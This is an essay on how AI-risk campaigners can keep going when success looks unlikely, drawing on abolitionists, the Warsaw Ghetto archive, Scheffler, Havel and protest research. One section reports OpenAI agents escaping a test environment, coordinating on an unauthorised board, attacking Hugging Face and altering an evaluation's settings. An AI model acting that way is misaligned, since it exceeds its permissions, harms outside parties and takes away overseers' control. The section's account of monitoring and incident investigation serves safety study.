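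*AI as Normal Technology* treats alignment as only one of the ways to control AI. It also recommends auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs for its task. If one of these fails, another may catch the problem. The essay argues for resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, over keeping advanced AI in a few hands, which it says would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes its warning that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal, for instance by increasing inequality.

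The two have since defended this view without changing it much. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that interest in their essay had grown among people disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5. They thought this was strange, because a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is going. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades". On catastrophic risks, he concludes, "We have work to do but we're on track".

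One critic, in *AI is not normal technology* (2026), suspects that the essay they criticize is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting that too. That may explain its popularity, but the essay could still be correct. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute it either, since a system can prove theorems without controlling anything.

Slow adoption protects best against harms that come through products. A hospital can try an AI system on one ward and drop it if it makes mistakes. But AI companies can use a new model in their own research before any hospital has heard of it, and they have strong reasons to do so quickly. Resilience also has a limit, because a society can recover from a disaster only if enough people survive with some control over what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on their safeguards stopping a catastrophe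 early enough for people to recover.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable incident that shows a danger before the worst case happens. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) uses the term for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part over six days. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it thought was isolation, and the agents were looking for a way to get past the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

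The incident poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI had not given the agents permission to attack another company, and slow adoption was no protection because the agents were still inside the company that made them. But the damage was limited, people found out, and outside investigators published an account within about six weeks, which is roughly how a society corrects its errors with a normal technology.

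The attack also led OpenAI to pay closer attention to its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine what had gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

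But learning from the attack took time. The activities that led to it had begun in May, two months before it peaked on 11–13 July. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers and changed the settings of an evaluation. People at first believed that only one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. The actual number was several hundred times higher, and they could hardly have drawn the right lessons before they knew that.

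METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. Aviation investigators work in a similar way and have made flying much safer, but they had the advantage that each new aircraft was usually not much more powerful than the last.

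So warning shots do occur, and they can change behaviour. This is some comfort to anyone who expected no visible trouble before a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because the agents at Hugging Face were too weak to keep OpenAI from stopping them. The new monitoring also depends partly on reading what agents write while they reason, which is less reliable with newer models. The researchers Axios cites think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

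It is impossible to tell from one case whether the risk is falling or rising by a tenth after each incident. OpenAI's monitoring is better than it was in July, but its agents are also more capable.

### Defeats that were already final

When the abolitionists failed, the people they were trying to save often had no second chance, just as people facing AI may have none. According to Mullen, British ships made more than 2,000 further slaving voyages from 1793, after the Commons had voted for gradual abolition, and carried over 583,000 Africans. That is more than 100 people a day until the trade ended. Wilberforce could introduce another bill, but it would come too late for those who had died on the crossing, and most of those who survived it died enslaved.

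Historians disagree about how many of these people an earlier vote could have saved. Mullen considers Dundas a "great delayer" of abolition, whereas Tom Devine argues that ending the trade in the 1790s was close to impossible whatever Dundas did. Either way, the captives did not share the comfort that an abolitionist could take from the next session of Parliament. In 1993, AIDS activists who expected a better drug in a few years likewise had friends who would not live that long.

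Unlike earlier defeats, extinction would destroy the cause along with the people. After each defeat in Parliament, there were still captives to save and campaigners to save them, but neither would remain if AI killed everyone.

The contrast is also overstated for campaigners for AI laws, who can lose a vote and try again as long as no catastrophe happens. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, for example, can reintroduce their bill to ban superintelligence. Suppose that each year campaigners have a 5% chance of winning a lasting halt and, if they fail, the world has a 5% chance of catastrophe. Over 20 years, they have a 45% chance of winning first, a 42% chance of catastrophe coming first, and a 13% chance that neither happens. Without the danger, their chance of winning would be 64%, so the danger removes some of the benefit of being able to try again but leaves most of it.

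Waiting can also be fatal, since a long halt to AI development could be as final as a catastrophe for someone old or gravely ill. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette. His reason is that 170,000 people already die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

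Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence arrives safely and stops ageing. Launching it immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If safe superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves out the generations that extinction would prevent. Anyone who cares about those generations will accept far less risk.

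When Bostrom allows for progress in safety, he often finds a delay worthwhile, typically one of less than ten years. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. But this plan works only if researchers can use the pause to make the system safer, which requires that what they learn before full use still holds afterwards. Heart surgeons have usually operated on other patients first, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers will have no such earlier cases to learn from.

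## Whether endurance needs a future that remembers

Earlier campaigners who expected to lose in their own lifetimes often hoped for three things from the future generations that Bostrom leaves out of his calculation. Successors might finish the work, as Harriot Stanton Blatch helped to do for her mother. Later generations might vindicate the campaigners, as William Lloyd Garrison predicted in 1831, though he lived to see his country abolish slavery in 1865. And people who expected neither to win nor to survive could still hope that a record of what happened would reach somebody.

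All three hopes require people to exist later. If AI kills everyone, nobody will finish the work, judge it or read about it.

### The archive under the Warsaw Ghetto

In November 1940 the historian Emanuel Ringelblum organised a secret archive in the Warsaw Ghetto, where the Germans had confined the city's Jews. Its members called it Oyneg Shabes, "joy of the Sabbath", because its committee met on Saturdays. Samuel Kassow's *Documenting Catastrophe* describes how about 60 people collected diaries, testimonies, tram tickets, menus and sweet wrappers. Ringelblum wanted all of it because he thought future historians should decide what was important. In 1941 the group began a 1,600-page study of Jewish life under the occupation. Its members did not yet know that the Germans meant to kill nearly all of them, and Ringelblum probably hoped the study would help Polish Jews after the war.

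In July 1942 the Germans began deporting the ghetto's inhabitants to the Treblinka death camp, and by September they had sent more than 300,000. The archive's leaders decided to bury their papers at once. David Graber, who was 19, helped to hide the first batch under a school. He wrote a will on 3 August while the Germans were blocking off a neighbouring street, according to the Jewish Historical Institute's *What we’ve been unable to shout out to the world*. The Melbourne Holocaust Museum's *Showcase 16* includes a longer extract, in which he asked for no thanks. He would have liked to be there when somebody dug up the "great treasure", but wrote, "We will not live to see it". He hoped the archive would alert the world, and wrote that he and his friends could now die in peace.

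The writer Gustawa Jarecka began a history of the deportation that autumn, at Ringelblum's request. She wrote that a person could lose every hope except the hope that the suffering would make sense from a distance. She also wrote that the record must be thrown "like a stone under history's wheel" to stop it. She had finished only the introduction when the Germans deported her and her two children.

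Graber and Jarecka naturally talked about posterity, since they were writing for readers they would never meet. We can't tell from their words how much the thought of posterity helped them on other days. The archive's members also wrote for living readers, and sent four reports to London through the Polish underground, with accounts from people who had escaped from the death camps. But they kept collecting after they knew that few of them would survive, and by then they could expect little from the work except a record and perhaps justice for the killers.

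They could not be sure the record would survive either. In March 1944 Ringelblum, hiding in a bunker, worried in a letter that nobody who knew where the papers were would survive the war. According to Yad Vashem, a letter he wrote six days before the Germans found him, possibly the same one, settled who should inherit the archive. The Germans killed him and his family. Three members of the group survived, including Rachel Auerbach, who said they had had more luck saving documents than people. The three persuaded Jewish leaders to search the rubble. Searchers found ten tin boxes in September 1946, and building workers found two milk cans, with Jarecka's introduction inside, in December 1950. About 25,000 to 30,000 usable documents survive, but nobody has found the third batch.

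Yitzhak Schiper, one of Ringelblum's mentors, was less sure that a record would be enough. In the summer of 1943 he told a fellow prisoner in the Majdanek camp that everything depended on who wrote the history. If the murderers won, they might present the killing as a glorious achievement or wipe out the memory of Polish Jews. "Not even a dog will howl for us," he said. He firmly believed that Jews would write the history, but asked who would believe them. Kassow contrasts this with Ringelblum's confidence that the world would accept the truth if it had enough evidence.

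Ringelblum feared that nobody would find the papers, and Schiper feared that nobody would believe them. The archive shows that people can work for future generations without being sure their work will reach them. The comparison with AI risk is limited, because neither man had to wonder whether humanity would survive, and campaigning about AI in 2026 is nothing like living in the ghetto.

### Scheffler's asteroid

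In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that people depend on posterity much more than they realise, even when they aren't campaigning for anything. He doesn't believe in life after death, and uses "afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's own death.

He begins with what he calls the doomsday scenario. In it, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after you die. He thinks most people would be horrified, which suggests that they care about things they will never experience. They would also see less point in many of their own activities, even though they would have as much time for them as before.

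The asteroid would kill everyone you love who outlived you, which could explain the horror more simply. Scheffler therefore turns to the infertility scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). No woman has given birth for more than 25 years, so humanity is dying out, though nobody has to die early. In the novel most people sink into apathy, and even sex and good food lose much of their appeal.

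Scheffler finds this broadly plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them, and care less about them. He doesn't insist on every detail in the novel, and he is less certain that this would happen with food and fiction than with long-term projects.

He thinks projects are especially vulnerable if they may take a long time to succeed, or if their value comes from benefiting many people over a long time. Cancer research fits both descriptions, because a cure might take longer to find than humanity has left, and even one found tomorrow would help patients only for a short time. He puts "much social and political activism" in the same group, along with efforts to reform institutions and protect the environment. Work to sustain a tradition or a nation would suffer too, and so might art and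 scholarship, because people usually produce them for an audience.

Some things would still matter. People would want relief from severe pain, and friendship might become more important, although friends would have fewer shared interests to sustain their friendships. Scheffler's other exception is the survival of humanity. People in the infertile world would care about it intensely, which is why losing it would depress them.

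As Scheffler admits, all this rests on guesses about how people would feel in situations nobody has experienced. The novel is weak evidence. Hiller (2023) points out in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that James's characters also hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them, so ordinary selfishness explains part of the breakdown. Scheffler had considered a similar explanation and replied that people would hardly face the end calmly even if robots cared for the last old people.

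Scheffler also concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. He reasons that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon and nobody treats this as an emergency, but the end of all births would be a catastrophe. Hiller thinks this is a fallacy. A traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples and a dozen oranges can safely lose the apples, but will die if she then loses the oranges too. That doesn't show that oranges are worth more, because she could equally have lost the oranges first and survived. Likewise, the infertility scenario removes future people from a world where everyone alive is already going to die. Hiller's objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine the afterlife conjecture, because posterity can be essential to a campaigner's morale without mattering more to her than her own life.

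### What the last generation could still do

The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt replied to Scheffler's lectures that he had made the last generation's prospects look too bleak. Wolf argued that people could still find value in their present lives. Knowing that they were "all in this together", they might also feel a new solidarity with people they would otherwise never have known. Frankfurt said that whatever people value for its own sake would keep its value. For example, a painter could get enormous satisfaction from a marvellous picture even if everyone who might admire it would be dead within a month.

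Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, doubts this. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will cover the island soon after his death, before anyone can find it. Altshuler asks whether Frankfurt would still write his reply to Scheffler, and suspects that most people wouldn't, even if they found the question as interesting as ever. Writing is hard work, and people can believe that philosophy is valuable without being motivated to produce more of it. But the island removes contemporary readers as well as future ones, as Altshuler recognises, whereas Frankfurt's painter would still have friends who could look at the picture.

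Travis Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, asks how people ought to react to humanity's end, which may differ from how they would react. He thinks they could reasonably mourn the loss of the future and still lead lives as good as they had expected. Most jobs benefit living people. A cancer researcher in an infertile world could switch to fighting extreme poverty, where her efforts might save hundreds of children. If her new work added as much value to her life as she had lost, the end of humanity would not have made her life worse overall.

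Timmerman limits this argument to cases where most people have many years left and society keeps working. The infertility scenario can meet those conditions, but an AI catastrophe in 2029 would not. Suppose a donation saves a child who would otherwise have lived another 60 years. If everyone is certain to die in three years, the child gains only three years. If there is an even chance of that, the child gains 31.5 years on average, still more than half the usual benefit. So Timmerman's reply is much weaker for someone who is sure of an early end than for someone who thinks one is possible.

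Some projects would even become more urgent. Altshuler's example is saving the African rhino. If an asteroid is about to destroy the planet, saving the rhino has little point. But if humans are dying out from infertility, conservationists only need to protect it until the last poacher is gone, so their task has a definite end. Whether a project is still worth pursuing therefore depends on what is going to end, as well as when.

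### Schell and the "second death"

Thirty years before Scheffler's lectures, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) described the loss of posterity in *The Fate of the Earth* to readers who were afraid of nuclear war. He distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from a "second death", the death of the species. To separate the two, he asked readers to imagine a substance that sterilised everyone on earth and did no other harm. No one would die any sooner, but the world would slowly empty. James's novel used the same infertility scenario ten years later.

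Schell explained the loss with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a "common world" of institutions, cities, art and knowledge, which people enter at birth and leave at death. Pericles could promise Athenian soldiers that their city would remember them, and Edmund Burke could call society a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, because both assumed that this world would outlast them. A nuclear war could destroy it and the memory of everyone who had already died. On this view, extinction would also end the remembrance that earlier campaigners have now, since nobody would be left to know that there had been an abolition movement or an archive in Warsaw.

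Schell didn't think this was a reason to give up. According to The New Republic, he thought that describing the horrors of nuclear war was as likely to produce apathy as action, so he went on to ask what extinction would mean. In one sense he found extinction less terrible than death, because people can avoid extinction.

The book came out in the year a million people marched to Central Park, and people mostly remember it as an inspiration for nuclear freeze activists, according to DIIS's *Today's debates on climate and species extinction can take inspiration from the nuclear age*. Nobody knows how many of the marchers had thought about a second death, but some people in the campaign had, and the thought did not stop them from marching. It is harder to say whether that thought could have sustained them for decades, since the freeze campaign lost momentum within a few years.

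One of Schell's arguments is less helpful. He wrote that the stake in extinction is infinite, and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity, so people must act as though they knew a nuclear war would end the species. If that were right, halving the chance of extinction would achieve nothing, because half of infinity is also infinity, and campaigners would have no reason to value partial progress.

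Schell, however, wanted people to treat extinction as certain *if* anyone used the weapons, without claiming that nuclear war was certain to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar conditional claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone can accept either claim and still think humanity has a future, provided nobody starts the war or builds the system.

### When extinction is uncertain

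Scheffler's thought experiments differ from the danger that AI campaigners describe in a way that matters a great deal for morale.

| Scenario | Do people die early? | Will anyone come afterwards? | Can anyone prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid after your death | Yes, everyone who outlives you by thirty days | No | No |
| Worldwide infertility | No | No | No, as far as people know |
| AI catastrophe | Yes, if AI kills everyone | Only if people avoid it or survive it | Perhaps |

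In the first two scenarios, the future is already lost when people decide what to do. A cancer researcher who finds a cure just before the asteroid hits has succeeded, but has almost nobody to treat. Someone trying to prevent extinction can't be in that position. If she succeeds, later generations will be there to benefit, because she was trying to ensure that they would exist.

Scheffler's conjecture therefore threatens a campaigner's other work more than the campaign. Suppose a medical researcher expects results in 2050. Her project loses a tenth of its expected value if humanity has a 90% chance of lasting until then, and nine tenths if the chance is 10%. But adding one percentage point to the chance of survival is worth the same in either case, so preventing extinction is nine times as valuable, relative to her research, at 10% as at 90%. Gaining that point may be much harder when the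 odds are bad.

Scheffler comes close to saying this. He writes that people can do nothing to survive their own deaths but can help humanity survive by acting on climate change and nuclear proliferation, and he calls it "a stroke of good fortune" that they have more control over the future.

The novel he relies on also supports the point. Its main plot is about a woman who unexpectedly becomes pregnant and a few people who try to keep her and the baby safe. They live in the same depressed world as everybody else, but one uncertain pregnancy gives them something urgent to do. James invented the story, so it proves nothing about how real people behave. Still, the rescuers are better models for AI campaigners than the apathetic majority.

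None of this makes posterity as comforting as it was for Garrison. A campaigner who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of survival has a good reason to work for future generations, but she also thinks they will probably never exist, and she may find that hard to forget when she pictures their gratitude. The conjecture is about how people feel as well as what they have reason to do, and a valid argument about expected value may not make anyone feel better.

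### Who could say they were right

AI campaigners have a weaker hope of being vindicated by history than of helping future people. If they are right about the danger and fail, there may be nobody left to admit that they were right. If they succeed, the catastrophe won't happen, and later generations may conclude that it never would have. Engineers had this problem after they fixed the "millennium bug" in computers. So little went wrong on 1 January 2000 that many people decided the danger had never been serious. Garrison didn't have this problem after slavery was abolished in the United States in 1865, because slavery had plainly existed.

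A campaigner might still be vindicated if a serious warning shot convinced people, or if researchers later showed that an abandoned system would have been lethal. But if she needs that vindication, she is hoping for a fairly unlikely combination of events, in which the danger was real, people avoided it, and they also found out how close they had come to disaster. She would do better to hope that people are alive in 2100, even if they think her warnings were unfounded.

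If a noble failure ended in extinction, nobody would remember it. Graber had finished his task once the boxes were in the ground, whatever happened to him the next day. An AI campaigner has no such task, because after extinction nobody would be left to read a record. It is a question about integrity whether having acted well is enough when nobody will ever know.

AI could also take control permanently and leave some people alive. Those people might remember the campaign, but might know only what the systems in charge let them know. Schiper's fear that the victors would write the history fits this outcome better than it fits extinction.

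Keeping a record is still worthwhile, because it could be useful in any future that has people to read it. Schell thought every generation would have to guard against nuclear extinction, because people could not unlearn how to build the weapons. If governments had dismantled every warhead, they would have gained only the time it took to make new ones. An AI treaty would have the same weakness. After 30 years, many of the officials enforcing it would be too young to remember 2026, and companies would be telling them that the old fears were exaggerated. The officials would need to know what the agents did at Hugging Face, what the agents' builders expected, and why their own predecessors thought stopping was worthwhile.

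## Reasons to continue that do not require victory

Some reasons for continuing depend much less on the outcome than keeping a record for future officials does. Václav Havel wrote the best-known account of them when he had little reason to expect success. In 1977 he had helped launch Charter 77, a document asking the Czechoslovak government to respect human rights and its own constitution. A year later it had about a thousand supporters in a country of 15 million. The police were watching Havel constantly, and in 1979 he went to prison for nearly four years.

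### Living in truth

Havel (1978), in *The Power of the Powerless*, imagines the manager of a greengrocer's shop who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window. The manager has no interest in the workers. He displays the slogan because headquarters sent it with the vegetables, everyone else displays one, and refusing could mean trouble. Havel thinks its real message is that the manager is afraid and therefore obedient. He would be ashamed to say that openly, but he can hide it behind the slogan's noble words.

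Each slogan also puts pressure on other people. A woman who walks past the greengrocer's shop has hung a similar one in her office corridor. Neither reads the other's slogan, but together the slogans make obedience look normal. Havel therefore thinks everyone is partly a ruler and partly a victim, although a prime minister bears far more responsibility than a greengrocer.

Then one day the greengrocer stops putting up slogans and voting in elections he knows are a farce, and he starts saying what he really thinks at meetings. Havel calls this an attempt to live within the truth. The greengrocer loses his job as manager, some of his pay, his hopes of a holiday in Bulgaria and perhaps his children's chance of higher education.

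Havel gives a personal reason and a political one for doing it anyway. The personal reason is that the greengrocer recovers his dignity, whatever anybody else does, and Havel wrote that living in truth returns people to the "solid ground of their own identity". The political reason is that a system in which everyone has to pretend is in danger as soon as one person stops, because others can see that stopping is possible. Havel believed that many people, including officials, secretly wanted to stop, so dissidents could hope to win over "the soldiers of the enemy". But he described living in truth as an all-or-nothing gamble politically, and admitted that nobody could say when or whether these people would be won over.

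Only the personal reason still applies to someone who is almost sure to fail. The political reason also applies less well to AI. A regime built on a lie may collapse when enough people stop repeating it, but an AI system that could take over would be just as capable whatever people said about it. Honesty can still change what companies and governments do, especially when many people inside them share an unspoken fear. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a little like the greengrocer's refusal, since it seems to have made it easier for others in the industry to say what they already thought.

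### Havel's hope and Solnit's

Havel described hope in interviews with the journalist Karel Hvížďala in 1985 and 1986. In the passage reproduced in Havel Center's *Disturbing the Peace*, he distinguishes hope from optimism, which is the conviction that something will turn out well. Hope is "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out". He considered it a state of mind and thought it was deepest when prospects were worst.

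A bad outcome can't refute this kind of hope, but Havel's definition doesn't include a way to acquire it, so a reader who has lost hope may agree with the definition and feel no better. Havel said that people either have hope within them or don't. He thought it came from "elsewhere", from something transcendent that he, unlike Christians, could not describe.

The definition also leaves open what it takes for work to make sense. If a banned playwright writes an honest essay and the police burn it, he has still told the truth. It is harder to say what value is left in a research project whose only purpose was to prevent a catastrophe that then happens.

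The American writer Rebecca Solnit bases hope on uncertainty. In *Hope in the Dark*, published the year after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, she argued that people have room to act because they don't know what will happen, while optimists and pessimists both think they know and use this as an excuse to do nothing. Solnit collected cases in which protest had effects the protesters could not have foreseen. In one case, a woman felt foolish standing in the rain with a small group outside John F. Kennedy's White House. Years later she heard Benjamin Spock, the paediatrician who had become a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons, say that seeing a few women protest there in the rain had been a turning point for him.

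Solnit's hope is easier to acquire than Havel's, because people only have to admit how little they know. It suits AI risk fairly well, since even experts disagree enormously about the danger. But people have less reason for this kind of hope as they learn more. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 5% because she finds the situation baffling has more reason for it than someone with good evidence for the same figure, and someone certain of failure has none. The efforts Solnit describes also tend to take years to have an effect, and the most pessimistic campaigners don't expect to have that long.

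People who are nearly certain of failure can still have Havel's kind of hope, because it does not depend on the odds. Most people who call the situation with AI hopeless are not certain of failure, though, so they can also draw on hope that is based on the odds.

### Protest under repression

Psychologists can test whether people work this way, but they have usually studied protest in democracies, where it is fairly safe. Ayanian, Tausch and colleagues (2020), in *Resistance in Repressive Contexts*, surveyed 852 people in places where authorities were punishing protesters: 305 in Russia, 136 in Ukraine, 115 in Hong Kong and 296 in Turkey. Most of the Russians had already been active in some way.

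The Russian survey opened in May 2014, four days before a planned demonstration. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave an average rating of 2.6 to the likelihood that the protests would achieve their stated goals, such as ending corruption. They gave a higher rating, 3.4, to the likelihood that protests would strengthen the movement itself, for instance by increasing solidarity. Other questions measured their outrage at the treatment of protesters, their fear, how strongly they identified with the movement and whether they felt morally obliged to take part.

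Across the four surveys, believing that the protests would achieve their political goals did not predict who intended to join the next one, once Ayanian and colleagues had accounted for the other predictors. In the 2008 meta-analysis, by contrast, efficacy mattered about as much as injustice. Moral obligation was a good predictor in the surveys, with a standardised coefficient of 0.30. If two people differed by one standard deviation in how obliged they felt but were otherwise alike, their intentions would typically differ by 0.30 of a standard deviation.

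Identification with the movement mattered about as much. Its direct coefficient was 0.21, and it also made people feel more obliged, which adds 0.35 × 0.30, or about 0.11. Believing that protest would build the movement had a coefficient of 0.16, and outrage had one of 0.13. In Russia, but not in the other three places, people who expected the protests to succeed felt slightly less obliged to join, perhaps because they thought others would do the work.

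Repression seems to have backfired. People who saw a greater risk of arrest or injury were more willing to protest, mainly because they were more outraged and identified more with the movement. Most alignment researchers have no comparable motivation, since they don't face arrest for their work.

The surveys relied on volunteers who answered online, and they measured people's intentions at one moment. Duty may also be better at getting someone to an afternoon protest than at helping her have a good idea. But belief in building a movement has a counterpart in research. Someone who doubts that her field will solve alignment can still see that publishing a dataset or training a student makes the field stronger. How much this comforts her depends on whether she thinks the field has two years left or twenty.

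### Hope when success is unlikely

In *Against the odds*, Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt (2019) investigated whether hope can motivate people when optimism can't. Bury's thesis, *The Psychology of Hope*, describes two studies of this in detail. The first recruited 155 Australians through advertisements for a study of attitudes to climate change. On average, they put the chance that Australians' actions would help to slow climate change at 35%, and rated their optimism about this at 3.3 out of 7 and their hope at 4.6.

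Optimism rose steadily with the estimated chance of success, but hope rose steeply at low odds, levelled off in the middle and rose again when success looked likely. Going by the thesis's rounded coefficients, moving from no chance to a 10% chance adds roughly one point of hope, whereas moving from 50% to 60% adds almost nothing. People can apparently feel hopeful at poor odds as long as they see some chance of success.

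In the second study, 324 people rated separately how possible and how probable it was that Australians would help to mitigate climate change. Among people who cared a lot about the outcome, hope depended much more on possibility (0.45) than on probability (0.14). Among those who cared less, probability mattered more (0.54, against 0.16 for possibility). So two people can agree about the odds and still differ greatly in how hopeful they feel, because one is thinking about whether success is possible and the other about how likely it is.

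Bury and colleagues conclude that hope motivates people to act when the odds are poor. That may be right, but in these results hope accounted for little of the link between believing that success was possible and supporting climate action. Among the people who cared most in the second study, the direct link was 0.45, and the indirect link through hope was only 0.05. How much people cared was also a far better predictor than how hopeful they were (0.42 against 0.12). The thesis suggests that some of them may have felt a moral duty to act whether or not it would help, which would fit the findings about protesters. It also mentions earlier experiments that made people more hopeful without changing what they did.

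"Action" here meant answers to survey questions, such as whether people supported a carbon tax or would spend $10,000 on solar panels. The respondents were also in a much better situation than the one AI pessimists describe. A 35% chance is high by pessimists' standards, and slowing climate change even a little is worth something, while most of the pessimists see little value in slightly delaying extinction. The finding that seems most likely to apply to AI risk is that people who care about an outcome can respond to its mere possibility.

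What they hope for may also matter. *With a little help from my friends* cites a meta-analysis in which hope was linked to climate action most reliably when people hoped for engagement with the problem, rather than when they felt hopeful about climate change in general. By analogy, an alignment researcher might do better to hope that her colleagues will do excellent work this year than to hope that humanity will survive, because she has much more influence over her colleagues' work.

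### Why Plowshares activists persisted

Surveys taken at one moment provide little evidence about endurance, so it helps to look at the Plowshares movement as well. In 1980 eight people walked into a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania with household hammers and bottles of their own blood. They hammered on parts for nuclear missiles, poured the blood over documents and knelt to pray until the police came. They were acting out the prophet Isaiah's vision of nations beating their swords into plowshares. They received prison sentences of five to ten years.

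Over the next three decades or so, about 200 people took part in nearly 80 similar actions, according to the sociologist Sharon Nepstad's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement*. In the United States they typically went to prison for one or two years. They wanted to abolish war and weapons of mass destruction, and to persuade the church to reject the idea of a just war, but they achieved neither goal.

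Some campaigners never expected their actions to work. In 2002 three nuns cut their way into a missile site in Colorado, and a judge later sentenced them to between 30 and 41 months in prison. One of them, Carol Gilbert, told the court she had known that "this little hammer wasn't going to stop the Minuteman missile", but that she could tell God the missile was not there in her name.

Nepstad spent three years studying the movement, living alongside activists, surveying them by post and conducting 35 interviews. In *Strategic Changes and Cultural Adaptations*, Nepstad and Vinthagen (2008) then compared what happened when people took the idea abroad. Stellan Vinthagen had helped to found the Swedish branch, so he knew it well but was not a neutral observer. Activists there argued over whether they cared more about "witnessing or winning".

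| Branch | Main aim | How members supported each other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Moral witness | Shared faith, communal houses and regular retreats | Lasted for decades |
| Britain, "orthodox" group | Moral witness | Shared faith, but few communities, most of them fragile | Four actions in about ten years |
| Sweden | Increasingly, political results | A commune that broke up, then a membership organisation | Collapsed in 2000 after bitter disputes |
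| Britain, Trident Plowshares | Political results | Groups of 3 to 15 people, with rules fixed in advance | Still active after ten years, with more than 2,000 arrests |

A group's aim alone doesn't explain whether it lasted. Moral witness was enough to sustain the Americans, but the orthodox group in Britain had the same beliefs and barely got started. The Swedes and Trident Plowshares both wanted results, but only Trident Plowshares survived. It also asked much less of its members, who usually risked only a small fine.

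Practical support seems to explain more. Nearly 60% of the American activists in Nepstad's survey had lived for at least a year in a Catholic Worker community, where members share their possessions and shelter the poor. These communities also looked after the families of people in jail, according to Times Higher Education's review of *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement*. The Swedes tried to copy these communities, but they quarrelled over the commune's purpose, and their country had no tradition of living that way.

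None of this is conclusive, because there were only four branches and they differed in religion, law and the weapons they opposed. Nepstad also did not interview people who were in prison or facing charges. One of the Americans' supports is unavailable to most alignment researchers. Hasse Leander, a Swedish activist, said that many Americans in the movement left the results in God's hands, which fully answers worries about effectiveness for anyone who believes it. Help with childcare or money during a bad year does not depend on religious belief, and a research organisation could offer it.

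Gilbert and her companions finished their task within an hour, and David Graber finished his once the boxes were buried in Warsaw, but an alignment researcher may never finish.

### What people in AI safety say sustains them

Few people have studied how alignment researchers keep going, so the best evidence is what some of them have written. In 2023 a writer on LessWrong noticed that many acquaintances found it hard to stay motivated because they thought their projects would probably fail. The writer proposed treating belief that a plan will work, good feelings about it and effort as separate things. The post describes two imaginary people, Bob and Carol, who both work hard despite putting their chances of success below 10%. Bob is proud of his colleagues for trying, while Carol is frustrated with herself and possibly her whole civilisation.

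Carol may continue out of habit, to impress her friends, because she sees herself as someone who tries, or because she has someone to protect. The writer sometimes felt like Bob and sometimes didn't. Carol's motives are ordinary, which makes them more believable, because people who want to look heroic don't usually mention impressing their friends.

One reader observed that most soldiers fight for the others in their squad and for what their families expect of them. Another chose the best available option and then almost never thought about the odds unless there was big news. A third kept repeating that there was still hope, and tried not to question this too much for fear of becoming miserable.

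In a 2025 post, a new parent compared expecting an AI catastrophe to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that the patient was everyone. The parent rejected comforting beliefs and deliberate distraction, and recommended making room for grief while still enjoying meals, music and time with one's child. The parent also asked how a good person would live in such times, and the answer was that a good person wouldn't give up and retire to the countryside.

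The parent's reasons are closer to Solnit's, although this sounds like Havel. The parent guessed that things might have a 3% or 5% chance of going well, and thought a good person keeps trying because miracles are possible and the future could be extraordinarily good. Much of this argument depends on that small chance.

In *Against Desperation*, Seru (2026) doesn't expect any meaningful pause in AI development. She thinks there is a good chance that AI able to outperform top human experts will exist within three years, without the kind of alignment researchers want. She thinks people and AI systems could still flourish together, though many people would say humanity had lost by then. She asks people to start by keeping their promises to the models. Her hope depends on a claim about what such systems will want, which could turn out to be false.

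Like the dissidents' memoirs, this testimony comes mostly from people who persisted, and some of them may be describing how they would like to cope. Still, none of them relies on integrity alone. They cite a mix of duty, friends, habit and a remaining chance of success, which is roughly what one would expect from the surveys.

### When integrity rewards gestures

Integrity is a risky motive in a cause where only the result counts. If everyone dies because a safety test missed something, it won't matter how sincere the testers were. Someone who mainly wants to be able to live with herself might resign publicly when she could have done more good by staying and fixing a tedious problem. Or she might stay in a job that makes her feel responsible but achieves nothing.

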